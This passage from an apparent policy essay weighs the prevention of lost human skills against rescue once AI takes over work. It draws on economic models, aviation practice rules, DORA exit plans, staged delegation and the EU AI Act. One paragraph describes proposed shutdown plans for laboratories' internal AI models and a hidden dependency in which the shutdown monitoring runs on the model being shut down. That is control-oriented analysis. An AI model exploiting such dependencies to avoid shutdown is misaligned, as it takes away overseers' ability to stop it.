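| Money for retraining | Indirect: people still have to learn | Limited by teachers and places to practise | Months for returners, years for newcomers | Government or employer, with teachers |
| Recalling former staff | Good if they left recently | Shrinks each year | Weeks, if hiring checks are quick | Employers who know them |
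| Experts from abroad | Good | Only if other countries kept the skill | Days for remote work, longer for moves | Foreign experts and local regulators |
| Archives and procedures | Information, not skill | Easy to copy | Immediate if offline | Staff who can already use them |
| AI tutors | Teaching, not finished skill | Large while sound systems exist | Still limited by practice | A trustworthy system and a way to check learners |
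| Another AI supplier | Output, not human judgment | Limited by spare computers | Hours if tested beforehand, perhaps months if not | A supplier without the same fault |
| Standing reserve | Good, often at a lower standard | Fixed beforehand | Immediate | Staff who have kept practising |

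## How irreversibility shifts the balance between prevention and rescue

If emergency measures could restore most of a lost capacity, a government might reasonably wait until a loss occurred and save the yearly cost of standing reserves and limits on delegation. Many economists took this view of financial crises before 2008. They thought it better to repair the damage after a crash than to restrain a boom, because restraints seemed too blunt, unpredictable or costly. This view became known as the Greenspan doctrine, after Alan Greenspan, chair of the US Federal Reserve until 2006.

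### Prevention and rescue in a financial model

Jeanne and Korinek (2013), in *Macroprudential Regulation Versus Mopping Up After the Crash*, built a model to test when the doctrine holds. In their model, people borrow to spend now, receive an uncertain income later, and borrow again if that income is low. Each borrower owns an asset, and lenders lend at most a fraction φ of its price because they could seize no more than that. In a bad year, all the borrowers run short of cash together. In the fire sale that follows, the asset's price falls, so lenders lend less, which leaves borrowers with even less cash and lowers the price again.

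A rescue sets off the same loop in the opposite direction. If m is the cash a borrower has left after repaying old loans, and s is the government's help, then while the lending limit binds the borrower can spend

c = (m + s) / (1 − φ)

When φ is 0.9, as in Jeanne and Korinek's numerical illustration, each extra unit of help raises spending by ten units. The help raises the price of the asset, so everyone can borrow more, which raises the price further.

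The government can tax or cap borrowing before a crisis, and it can subsidise borrowers during one. Lenders pay for the subsidy through taxes, which do some harm themselves. Jeanne and Korinek find that the government should generally use both tools. Because the taxes do harm, the government stops subsidising borrowers before it has removed the whole shortage, and a limit on borrowing set in advance reduces the damage that remains. But a limit strict enough to rule out every crisis would also prevent a lot of useful borrowing. In their numerical illustration, about two-thirds of the benefit of the best policy comes from rescue and one-third from the limit.

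Korinek and Jeanne point out in a conference version of the paper that rescue has one clear advantage over a limit. A government rescues people only once a crisis has arrived, whereas a limit applies in every year that might lead to one.

The cap on debt should be looser when rescue tools are better. In the published version, Jeanne and Korinek (2020) describe two extreme cases in which limits on debt are unnecessary. In one, rescue costs nothing and doesn't favour particular borrowers. In the other, the promise to lend is enough to prevent the crisis, as the government's guarantee was in Diamond's example of a bank run. But if the government pays borrowers in proportion to their old debts, people borrow more in the hope of being rescued (moral hazard), and a more generous rescue can then require a higher tax on borrowing.

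Jeanne and Korinek also prove the converse for finance, that a government able to do little in a crisis should set a tighter cap on debt beforehand. Their model contains loans and an asset price but does not include people learning or losing skills. It therefore does not establish that governments should limit delegation to AI more strictly than they limit bank borrowing, though one might infer this because governments can do so little when people lose a skill.

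The inference has a sound basis, because damage of any kind is worth more effort to avoid when nobody can repair it later. It is weaker on how well prevention works. In the model, a debt cap controls borrowing exactly, but no rule can fix how much skill a radiologist retains. In Park and colleagues' simulation, people lost most of their ability even when they had to do a fifth of their work unaided. If limits on delegation work much less well than limits on debt, weak rescue doesn't by itself show that a government should rely more on limiting delegation.

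### How much a weak rescue adds to the value of prevention

Suppose a health service has a 10% chance of losing a capacity worth 100. If the loss occurs, the service can spend 5 on emergency measures, which recover 80 in one case and only 10 in the other.

| | Good rescue | Poor rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before rescue | 100 | 100 |
| Recovered | 80 | 10 |
| Cost of the rescue | 5 | 5 |
| Total cost if the loss occurs | 25 | 95 |
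| Expected cost at a 10% chance | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Value of halving the chance | 1.25 | 4.75 |

In general, if the chance of a loss L is p, and a rescue that costs k recovers R, the expected cost is

p × (L − R + k)

A limit that halves the chance is therefore worth almost four times as much when rescue is poor. If the limit costs 3, the health service should adopt it only when rescue is poor.

Irreversibility does not justify every preventive limit. With the same numbers, if no rescue were possible, halving the chance of the loss would be worth 5, so a limit that costs 6 would still be a mistake.

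The probability of the loss matters as much as the quality of the rescue. If the chance of the loss is 1% instead of 10%, halving that chance is worth less than 0.5 even when rescue is poor. That is less than the limit was worth with a good rescue and a 10% chance. Nobody knows the chance that a country will one day badly need radiologists who can read scans unaided, and two reasonable people could easily differ by a factor of ten. They would then value the limit very differently, even if they agreed about irreversibility.

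R also depends on what has failed. The same hospital belongs in the left-hand column if a second supplier can take over from a failed one, but in the right-hand column if every comparable system fails. A government that plans only for the failure of a single supplier, which is more common, will therefore undervalue prevention.

### The value of keeping the choice open

The calculation so far treats prevention as a way to reduce a known risk, but a limit can also give people time to find out how large the risk is.

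Two economics papers from 1974 analyzed the value of keeping options open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered activities with uncertain environmental costs. Waiting a year to dam a valley leaves both choices available, whereas building the dam destroys the valley permanently. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar choice, a proposed ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

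Suppose an agency can delegate a task to AI fully or partly. Full delegation earns 10 in the first period. In the second, there is a 70% chance that it earns another 10 and a 30% chance that the agency needs skills its staff no longer have and loses 40. Partial delegation earns only 6 in the first period, but by the end of that period the agency learns whether it will need those skills. It can then delegate fully and earn 10 or withdraw and earn nothing.

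| | First period | Second period, good outcome (70%) | Second period, bad outcome (30%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | 10 | 10 | −40 | 5 |
| Partial delegation | 6 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Full delegation, reversible for 5 | 10 | 10 | −5 | 15.5 |

Partial delegation is much better if full delegation is irreversible. If the agency could reverse full delegation at a loss of 5, full delegation would be better by 2.5.

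The agency can have reason to be cautious even when it could recover lost skills. If recovery costs c, full delegation is worth 17 − 0.3c, so partial delegation is better once c exceeds about 13.3. At a cost of 20, for example, the agency could still get its skills back, but it would do better not to risk losing them.

Option value is the part of this that comes from learning. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines it by comparing someone who will learn the outcome before choosing again with someone who has to choose on present expectations. If B₁ is the second-period result with full delegation and B₀ is the result without it, then

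option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

where E means the expected value. An agency that learns first gets 10 in the good case and nothing in the bad one, or 7 on average. An agency that doesn't learn expects full delegation to lose 5 in the second period, so it withdraws and gets nothing. The option value is therefore 7.

Option value is never negative, because the agency can always ignore what it has learned. It is positive only if the agency learns something while it can still change its decision, so an agency that will learn nothing has little reason to wait.

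Ignoring option value can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose partial delegation earned 4 in the first period instead of 6. An analyst who used only averages would value partial delegation at 4 and full delegation at 5, and so would recommend full delegation. With learning included, partial delegation is worth 11.

An irreversible action can still be the right choice for an agency. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's warning that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and that people should then weigh those benefits against the costs as usual. In the example, full delegation would be the better choice if the chance of the bad outcome were below 10%, even though the agency could never undo the delegation.

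The original results also depend on the choice being fairly simple, such as whether to build the road. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for waiting holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. But the case can fail if people are very unwilling to accept less now for more later.

### How slowly to adopt a technology that might be harmful

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to AI across a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. For example, they suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

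In a simplified version of their condition, a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the immediate gain, where Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology. The bracket on the right is the sector's loss if it gets stuck with a harmful technology. This loss is the old output, gone for good, plus harm equal to δ times the new output, minus the new output itself. ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the two technologies. The loss counts in proportion to μ (the current belief that the technology is harmful), λ (the rate at which such harm would come to light) and η (the chance that the sector can't switch back).

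Irreversibility is the only reason for delay in this model. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, the right side would disappear, and each sector should adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one.

The case for delay weakens as years pass without harm. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that the technology is harmful and assume that the harm would take an average of 20 years to appear. After 20 years without harm, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. They also assume that half the sectors couldn't switch back and that the harm would be between one and five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

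In the model, a more promising technology should spread more slowly because its harm grows with its capability. Faster growth also makes a short delay less important, since most of the benefit lies far in the future. The effect is large partly because the growth rate of 3.8% is so close to the discount rate of 4%. At 3.8% growth, harm that starts at one unit a year and grows with the technology has a present value of 500 units, compared with about 71 at 2.6%. If the harm is smaller than the benefits, faster growth calls for faster adoption instead.

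The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, and they depend on the starting point. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology is no better than the old one at first, so there is almost nothing to lose by waiting in the early years. Under their formula, no sector switches for about 18 years in the slower-growing case. If the technology were already 20% better at the start, the first sectors would switch after about three years and the last after about 35. Many AI systems are already clearly better than the old way of working, so the published paths probably overstate how long it is best to delay adopting them.

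### Learning by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the harm at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) calls this "lab learning" and shows what changes if people can discover a harm only by using AI. The table shows how each kind of learning affects adoption, compared with no learning.

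| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| People learn by using AI | Faster | Slower if they expect a net benefit, sometimes faster if they expect a net loss |
| People learn without using it | No change | Slower if they expect a net benefit, otherwise no change |

If people can reverse adoption and can learn only by using AI, they may want to adopt it even when they expect a loss at first. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 a year but has a 30% chance of doing harm worth 4 a year. The expected loss in the first year is 0.2. But a government that adopts AI everywhere learns within that year whether it does harm. If it doesn't, the government gains 1 in the second year, and if it does, the government withdraws it. Ignoring discounting, the expected gain over the two years is 0.5, while a government that waits learns nothing and gains nothing.

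Learning by use also makes caution less valuable in the delegation example. Suppose partial delegation reveals the bad outcome only half the time. The agency then has a 15% chance of missing the problem, delegating fully and losing 40. The total for partial delegation falls from 13 to 7, only slightly better than the 5 from full delegation.

Even when people can learn about something only by using it, they may not need to use it widely. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill to find out whether there is oil, but a few exploratory wells may be enough. They contrast this with wild plants that might have medical uses, which biologists can study without anyone developing the land. Deskilling is more like the oil, because researchers can hardly measure how AI affects doctors' skills unless some doctors use it. But the Polish and Norwegian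 colonoscopy studies needed only a handful of centres. This supports using AI in some hospitals and measuring the effects, rather than using it in all of them at once.

Wide adoption has another weakness as a way to learn about lost skills, because many of the losses are slow. Two hundred hospitals that use a system for two years can't show what happens to radiologists who spend ten years only checking its output. In the hypothetical profession that halved its hiring, the shortage began a decade after the cut. Gans's two-period model assumes that full adoption reveals any harm before the next decision, but evidence of a slow loss may arrive long after that decision is due. His argument for speed is much stronger for harms that appear within months, such as a system misreading a certain type of scan.

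Gans also discusses spending that makes a harm smaller if it occurs, which he compares to insurance. A standing reserve would limit the harm from lost skills in this way. Suppose a reserve reduces the agency's loss in the bad outcome from 40 to 10. Full delegation is then worth 14 before the cost of the reserve, compared with 13 for partial delegation. If the reserve costs less than 1, the agency does better to delegate fully and keep a reserve than to delegate partially.

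### Irreversible losses from caution

In *Laws of Fear* (2005) and a 2006 article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks too, and that some of the losses they cause are irreversible. If a country avoids nuclear power as a precaution and burns more coal instead, people may die from the pollution. A rule requiring governments to avoid every irreversible harm would forbid both choices.

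Holding back AI to preserve human skills can also cause irreversible losses. If a hospital withholds an AI system to protect its doctors' skills and a patient dies of a cancer the system would have spotted, that death is as irreversible as any loss of skill in the radiology department. Trainees who spend ten years learning a skill that nobody ever needs can't get those years back either. The OECD notes in its guidance on weighing costs and benefits that money spent on a policy can also be unrecoverable, for instance when it pays for equipment that has only one use.

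In the delegation example, the agency gives up 4 in the first period by waiting. Partial delegation remains the better choice as long as the agency gives up less than 12. If waiting also harms patients, and the harm is worth 9, partial delegation earns −3 in the first period and 4 in total. Full delegation earns 5, so it becomes the better choice even though it still carries a 30% chance of an irreversible loss of 40.

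Sunstein accepts that the option value of keeping a choice open can justify some sacrifice, as long as people count the irreversible losses on both sides. That condition weakens any argument that goes directly from "we couldn't get the skill back" to "we should limit the use of AI". The argument still holds where AI adds little and the skill would be hard to replace.

The harm from delaying an AI system is also easier to establish than the harm from adopting it. The patients who would benefit from the system are ill now, and a hospital may be able to count them. The people who would suffer from a lost skill are mostly future patients, and there may be fewer of them than the argument for caution assumes. The decision should still take them into account.

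### Why organisations may neglect a skill that nobody will rescue

An organisation that expects no rescue has reason to look after its own skills without any rule. But in Jeanne and Korinek's model, borrowers take on too much debt even when there is no rescue. A borrower who owes less has more cash in a bad year, which supports the price of everyone else's collateral, but she ignores this benefit because she gets nothing for it. If she expects an extra unit of cash next year to be worth 1.05 to her on average, and φ is 0.9, that unit is worth 1.5 to borrowers and lenders together, and correcting her choice would take a 30% tax on borrowing.

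A skill can support other organisations in the same way. Suppose a hospital could keep a team of radiologists in practice for 3 a year. If nine other hospitals could borrow the team in an emergency, it would reduce the expected loss at each of the ten by 1 a year. The team is worth 10 a year to the hospitals together but only 1 to the hospital that pays for it, so none pays. They could agree to contribute 0.3 each, but each would be better off if the other nine paid. The software engineers in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model of knowledge collapse neglect shared knowledge for the same reason.

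Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that firms that bear only part of the harm from a new technology adopt it too early, and that the first adopters may be the firms whose use of it does the most harm to others. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of cyber attacks that spread between firms, each firm spends too little on prevention for the same reason, and the shortfall is larger the further an attack could spread.

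The neglect is worse when the harm is years away. A hospital manager who expects to leave in five years won't be there for a shortage that begins in ten. Even an owner who plans to stay may discount the shortage heavily, since a loss of 100 in twenty years is equivalent to a loss of about 38 today at an interest rate of 5%, and about 15 at 10%.

Courts could in principle make organisations pay for the harm they cause. The legal economist Steven Shavell compared such liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when firms know more than the regulator about the risks of their work, and it saves administrative costs because courts act only after harm has occurred. Regulation works better when a firm couldn't pay for the harm it might do, or when it would probably escape a lawsuit.

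Suppose a company has assets of 20 and a 10% chance of causing harm of 100. A precaution that costs 3 would halve the chance. It would reduce expected harm by 5, but the company can never pay more than 20, so its expected payments would fall by only 1. If victims sue only half the time, the company saves just 0.5. Either saving is less than the cost of the precaution, so the threat of a lawsuit won't persuade the company to take it.

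Shavell's case for regulation applies quite well when a whole profession loses skills. If a country runs short of radiologists in 2045 because hundreds of hospitals hired fewer trainees around 2030, a patient can't show which hospital's decision delayed her diagnosis. The hospitals probably had no legal duty to train anyone. Liability is more useful when one hospital lets an unqualified doctor sign off an AI system's mistake, because the victim and the hospital are easy to identify. Shavell's point about knowledge still counts against detailed rules, because a hospital is likely to know better than a ministry which of its skills are worth keeping.

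A government might also try to make organisations careful by promising not to help them. Jeanne and Korinek find that if limits on borrowing work badly, a government should commit itself to a smaller rescue, so that borrowers take fewer risks. Such a promise would be hard to make about human capacity. A health ministry that had refused in advance to help hospitals that neglected training would have to carry out the threat while patients waited for scans. Hospitals know this, and know that the ministry is most likely to relent if they all get into trouble together.

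Collecting money for a rescue in advance doesn't necessarily help either. Jeanne and Korinek consider a bailout fund that the government builds from a tax on borrowers. Borrowers respond by borrowing more, and the result is the same as if the government could offer no rescue at all. Hospitals that paid into a national reserve of radiologists might likewise keep fewer radiologists of their own. Jeanne and Korinek add that pooled funds do help against risks that strike one borrower at a time. By the same reasoning, a shared reserve would be useful if the hospitals' AI systems failed at different times, but a reserve sized for separate failures couldn't cover all the hospitals at once.

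## Limits that could be set in advance, and their costs

If hospitals and agencies neglect skills that they would all need in an emergency, a government can set rules before anything goes wrong. It could require staff to practise without AI, protect training places for newcomers, require tested plans for withdrawing a system, or let an organisation delegate more to AI only after showing that people can take the work back. Airlines and banks already follow somewhat similar rules, though legislators mostly wrote them for other purposes.

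### Regular practice without AI

A practice rule requires people to do some of their work unaided so that they don't forget how. Aviation has long dealt with this loss of skill, because airline pilots fly by hand for only a small part of the average flight, usually take-off and landing, according to the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022).

US law requires airline pilots to practise some manual flying in a simulator, but practice on ordinary flights is only recommended. eCFR's *Pilots*, a section of the federal aviation rules, requires airlines to train pilots in manoeuvres such as slow flight and a hand-flown departure and arrival. FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encourages airlines to let pilots occasionally fly an entire departure or arrival by hand when conditions permit. The 2022 guidance repeats this and says it is not legally binding. Europe's regulator gave similar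 non-binding advice in EASA (2013).

The FAA also advises airlines against setting quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It prefers to let the captain decide when to fly by hand, since doing so is harder in bad weather or crowded airspace.

Nobody has good evidence for a quota of unaided work in medicine or office work. Park and colleagues tested the 20% rule only in a simulation. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors still did nearly half of their procedures without AI after it was introduced, but their unaided detection fell. If AI caused that decline, regular unaided practice didn't prevent it.

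Examiners can check a pilot's skill in a simulator, but FAA guidance warns that pilots know many of the required exercises so well that the results may not reflect their skill at anything else. It recommends less familiar tests, such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without the usual automated guidance. Testing only the last stretch, with the aircraft already set up to land, would show whether a pilot can control the aircraft but would reveal little about whether she can plan an approach. If a hospital tested its radiologists on the same fifty scans every year, their results could also reflect familiarity with those scans more than skill at reading new ones.

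It is harder to check whether airlines follow voluntary advice. The FAA funded a voluntary survey, run by the research organisation MITRE, to ask airlines what they had changed after the 2017 alert and what data they had used to judge the results. Some pilots may also get less practice than others. Long flights carry extra pilots, and the FAA warns that some of them may get too little time at the controls.

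### Protected training places

Practice rules help people who already have a skill. To keep a profession supplied with new experts, a government could require or pay employers to train a minimum number of juniors. This would protect against the delayed shortage that follows a cut in hiring.

Governments already support training through subsidies and levies. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, pays teaching hospitals part of the cost of training doctors. Since 2017, Britain has charged large employers a levy of 0.5% of their pay bill, which they can spend on apprenticeships. Neither law requires trainees to learn to work without AI.

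The levy also shows how such a rule can fail. In its first full year, apprenticeship starts in England fell to about 376,000, from about 495,000 the year before. Many employers spent the money on courses for existing staff, including managers. An inspector can easily count training places, but it takes much more work to find out whether a trainee is learning to read scans or only to approve an AI system's findings. An exam taken without AI at the end of training would help inspectors tell the difference.

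The training places could be fairly cheap for a small profession. Suppose a government pays for the 50 places a year that the hypothetical profession cut when it halved its intake. Training takes ten years, so the government would eventually support 500 juniors at a time. If each junior costs an employer 20,000 a year more than an AI system that does the same work, the government would pay 10 million a year, or 4,000 for each of the profession's 2,500 experts. The juniors may lose more than the government does, because they could spend ten years learning work that nobody needs them to do.

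### Exit plans and rehearsed withdrawal

An exit plan sets out how an organisation would stop using a system and who would do the work afterwards. It protects the organisation's ability to leave a supplier, which the organisation can lose even while its own staff still have the skill to do the work.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required exit plans from banks and other financial firms since January 2025. If an outside supplier's technology supports a critical or important function, the firm must be able to leave that supplier without disrupting its business or harming the quality of its service. It must document its plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must also oblige the supplier to continue the service for an adequate transition period. These rules would usually cover an outside supplier's AI system that approves payments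 for a bank.

Supervisors can inspect the plans and contracts, and early results are mixed. Tuominen (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board, writes in *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks* that some banks are behind on renegotiating contracts and planning for continuity. The central bank intends to check their progress on site. *Ready for the next DORA audit?*, by the consultancy EY, describes a shift from reviewing policies to testing resilience in practice, though EY has an interest in making firms worry about audits.

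DORA has two weaknesses as a protection for human capacity. A firm may plan either to move the work to another supplier or to bring it back in-house, so it can comply without employing anyone who can do the work. The transition period is also useful only if the current supplier can still provide the service, and a bankruptcy or government ban may prevent that.

Mehta models his shutdown plans for laboratories' internal AI systems on living wills, the plans that large banks write for their own orderly closure. Laboratories would work out in advance how to interrupt or retire a dangerous model, which should also reveal hidden dependencies. For example, a laboratory might discover that its software for monitoring the shutdown runs on the model it wants to shut down. Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot that might later become law.

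Banks' living wills, their plans for being wound down in a crisis, have a mixed record. US regulators did review them, and in 2016 rejected those of five large banks as not credible. Swiss authorities had a plan for winding down Credit Suisse in 2023, but they arranged its sale to UBS instead. A benefits agency that has never tested its exit plan may be no more willing to use it in an emergency. It would learn more by switching the system off for a week and seeing which claims went unanswered.

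### Staged delegation

Under staged delegation, an organisation can hand over more work or cut more posts only after a rehearsal in which it returns to human operation for a time and meets a set standard. This prevents it from making a system hard to remove before anyone knows whether people could take over again.

Existing proposals resemble staged delegation but don't include the rehearsal. Mehta's stricter controls for riskier models include "deployment-velocity caps", which limit how quickly a laboratory can deploy them. His conditions concern the model's safety, and staged delegation would also test the people who have to replace the model.

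In the invented benefits agency, 400 officers decided 200,000 claims a year before the system arrived, and the agency wants to keep only 100 of them. Suppose it must first switch the system off for four weeks and finish with no more than 5,000 undecided claims. If n officers remain, the backlog after four weeks is

(200,000 − 500n) / 13

so the agency needs at least 270 officers to pass. At 50,000 each, the 170 officers it can't let go cost 8.5 million a year, more than half of the 15 million it hoped to save.

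This cost depends heavily on the standard. If officers only have to decide the more urgent half of the claims during the test, 100 officers finish with a backlog of about 3,850 urgent claims, and the agency passes without keeping any extra staff. A government may find it acceptable for the other claimants to wait four weeks.

Managers could make the test easier to pass by choosing a quiet month or bringing in temporary staff. An agency that passes could also lose the ability later, as officers retire or get out of practice. A regulator would therefore have to choose the dates and repeat the test, and each repetition would delay some claimants' decisions.

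### The skill to intervene or only the authority

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of their tendency to trust it too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

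These duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), new legislation has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding on benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act requires an officer who oversees the benefits agency's system to have some competence, but it doesn't state that she must be able to decide a claim without the system. A short course on the system's known faults might be enough to meet the requirement. A regulator could read "necessary competence" more strictly, since someone who can't assess a claim will struggle to recognise a wrong decision.

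| Rule or proposal | Status | What people must keep |
|---|---|---|
| US simulator training for pilots | Law | Skill in the listed manoeuvres |
| FAA advice on flying by hand | Guidance | Skill, through practice on ordinary flights |
| DORA exit strategies | Law | Ability to move the work, possibly to another supplier |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, but not yet in application | Authority to intervene, and competence to oversee |
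| Mehta's shutdown plans | Proposal | Ability to stop or retire a model |

Of these, only the aviation rules and advice are about doing the task by hand. Regulators had a strong reason to insist on it, because a pilot may have to take over in seconds and can't stop the aircraft to look for help.

### The cost of unaided colonoscopies

A rule requiring doctors to do some procedures without AI, to keep up their skills, could mean worse care for some patients every year. In 2024, Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled 44 randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of procedures with an AI detection program and in 36.7% without it.

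If a health service does 10,000 colonoscopies a year and requires doctors to do 20% of them without AI, 2,000 patients lose that advantage:

10,000 × 0.20 × 0.08 = 160

Under the rule, doctors would miss adenomas in about 160 patients a year in whom they would otherwise have found at least one. If doctors' unaided detection rate also fell by 6 percentage points, as in the Polish study, the difference would be 14 points and the number would rise to 280. The number could also be close to zero in some hospitals, since the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with their program than without it.

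Most adenomas never become cancer, and a later colonoscopy may find the ones that doctors missed. In the pooled trials, the program made little difference to the number of advanced growths found, which are the most dangerous. Halvorsen and colleagues estimated in a 2025 modelling study that AI would prevent about 11 cancers and 2 deaths over ten years for every 10,000 people screened. On that estimate, withholding AI from a fifth of those people would lead to about two more cancers and, on average, less than half a death.

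The rule's benefit may be even smaller. Suppose practice keeps unaided detection 6 points higher than it would be without practice, and that this matters only when the program is unavailable. The program would have to be unavailable for about 21% of all procedures before the rule helped doctors find as many adenomas as it caused them to miss. Even if doctors without practice would find no adenomas, the program would have to be unavailable for about 4% of procedures, or two weeks a year.

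On these numbers, colonoscopy is a poor candidate for a 20% rule, even though the best-known evidence of deskilling comes from it. A smaller share would do less harm (5% would mean 40 patients instead of 160), but nobody knows whether it would preserve any skill. The case for practice is stronger if it also helps doctors notice the program's mistakes, because they would benefit even if the program never stopped working.

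### Simulators and a second reading by AI

For some tasks, a hospital could avoid most of the harm to patients by having staff practise on past cases. A radiologist can read archived scans whose outcomes doctors already know, so no patient depends on her answer. If 20 radiologists each spend two hours of a 40-hour week on this, their department loses the equivalent of one full-time radiologist. The hospital has to pay for that time, but the practice doesn't cause missed findings.

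An archive of scans can show a radiologist rare diseases far more often than she would see them in practice. It is less good at testing whether she stays attentive through a long day of mostly normal scans. A colonoscopy simulator has the added difficulty of reproducing the feel of guiding a camera through the gut as well as the images. Even though airlines have excellent simulators, the FAA still wants pilots to fly by hand on real flights.

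Alternatively, the radiologist could read a real scan first and record her answer before she sees the AI's. If the AI then finds something she missed, she can correct the report before it reaches the patient's doctor. The recorded answers would also give the hospital a continuous measure of unaided skill, which could reveal a decline years before a failure did. European breast-screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram, so one could read it unaided while AI helps the other. The programme would then give up some of the time AI could have saved.

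The AI's second reading removes this drawback only if the radiologist takes it into account. In a 2022 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. A radiologist may also be less careful if she knows that the AI will check her work, in which case the practice would not prepare her to work without it.

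Colonoscopy is more awkward, because a program that spots an adenoma in the recording is too late if the doctor has already removed the camera. The program would have to withhold its marks until the doctor had inspected each stretch of the gut, then show them so that she could go back. This would prolong the procedure, and she might not find the same spot again.

### Skills that are not worth keeping

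People have good reason to let most replaced skills lapse. Nobody keeps lift operators in practice in case automatic lifts fail, because the passengers can take the stairs. Limits on every delegated task would waste an enormous amount of work, and people would probably come to resent even the few limits that mattered.

That is a strong argument for choosing carefully which skills to preserve, but it doesn't show that every skill is like operating a lift. People can take the stairs when a lift fails, but patients would have no similar fallback if automated scan reading failed and no radiologists were left. The US Naval Academy's return to teaching navigation by the stars also suggests that an organisation can misjudge a skill's future value, and such a mistake would be much harder to correct in radiology.

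A government can also make a limit expire unless somebody renews it. Mehta suggests such sunset clauses to stop a government from abusing powers over AI laboratories, but they would work here too. For example, a hospital or ministry could be required to show every five years that the skill was still worth maintaining. The rule would end if AI systems had proved dependable and failures had become easy to cover.

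### Evasion and protection for incumbents

Organisations can comply with a rule on paper without keeping the skill it is meant to protect. A hospital might log unaided readings that took ten seconds each, or save the easiest scans for practice. Banks have similarly reduced their capital requirements by choosing favourable assumptions when they calculate their own risk. As Mehta explains, regulators responded with a floor, so a bank's own model can no longer reduce its measured risk below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. If the standard figure is 100 and the bank's model produces 50, the bank must use 72.5.

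A regulator could set a similar minimum for skill and check it by testing a random sample of staff on cases they haven't seen. That would be harder to evade than a count of hours, but the regulator would need its own experts to write and mark the tests. If a whole profession had lost the skill, the regulator might not have any such experts.

Rules also help some people and hurt others. Requiring radiologists to read scans unaided guarantees them work, and they would presumably help write the requirement. Mehta warns that compliance can become so expensive that only large companies can afford it. A small hospital with two radiologists would find it much harder to set aside practice time than a large one with twenty.

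A rule about results protects incumbents less than a rule about staff numbers. A results rule could require a hospital to show that it can get urgent scans read for 60 days without its AI system, and let the hospital choose how. Small hospitals could then share a team, as long as the team was large enough to serve all of them at once.

### Limits that one firm or country adopts alone

An organisation that limits its own use of AI may lose business to one that doesn't. If AI makes a task k times faster and staff must do a share q of the tasks unaided, the organisation needs

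(1 − q) + qk

times as much labour as a competitor that uses AI for everything. With a 20% rule, it needs 1.2 times as much if AI doubles people's speed, but 2.8 times as much if AI makes them ten times faster. The pressure to abandon a fixed share therefore grows as AI improves. A rule of two hours' practice a week would take about 5% of working time however fast the AI became.

Competition can lead a company to drop a voluntary limit. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Mehta reports that roadmaps and risk reports replaced the earlier commitments, and thinks this strengthens the case for formal shutdown plans.

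The pledge concerned dangerous AI models, not human skills, and it applied to one of the most competitive industries in the world. OpenAI suspended some of its training later the same year, so voluntary limits can still have some effect there. But a company can drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which is when the promise would matter. This supports putting important limits into law, so that competitors bear the same expense.

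National law doesn't bind competitors abroad, and Mehta expects uneven rules to create havens for firms that want to avoid them. He thinks common minimum standards among the United States, the EU and a third major jurisdiction would do much to prevent this. International agreement is much less urgent for many of the capacities in question. A hospital in Lyon doesn't lose its emergency patients to one in Seoul, and a benefits agency has no competitors. The objection that national limits leave foreign competitors free is strongest for AI laboratories and software companies, and weakest for public services.

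### Choosing which capacities to protect

A sensible choice starts with what would happen if the AI system stopped tomorrow. Let p be the yearly chance of a failure, D the number of days before either people or another system could take over, and h the harm for each day without the work. If a reserve of practised staff would prevent all of this harm, it is worth keeping when

p × D × h > yearly cost of the reserve

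The table applies this to three invented cases.

| Capacity | p | D | h | Expected yearly harm | Yearly cost of the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading urgent scans, no second supplier | 2% | 60 | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 500,000 |
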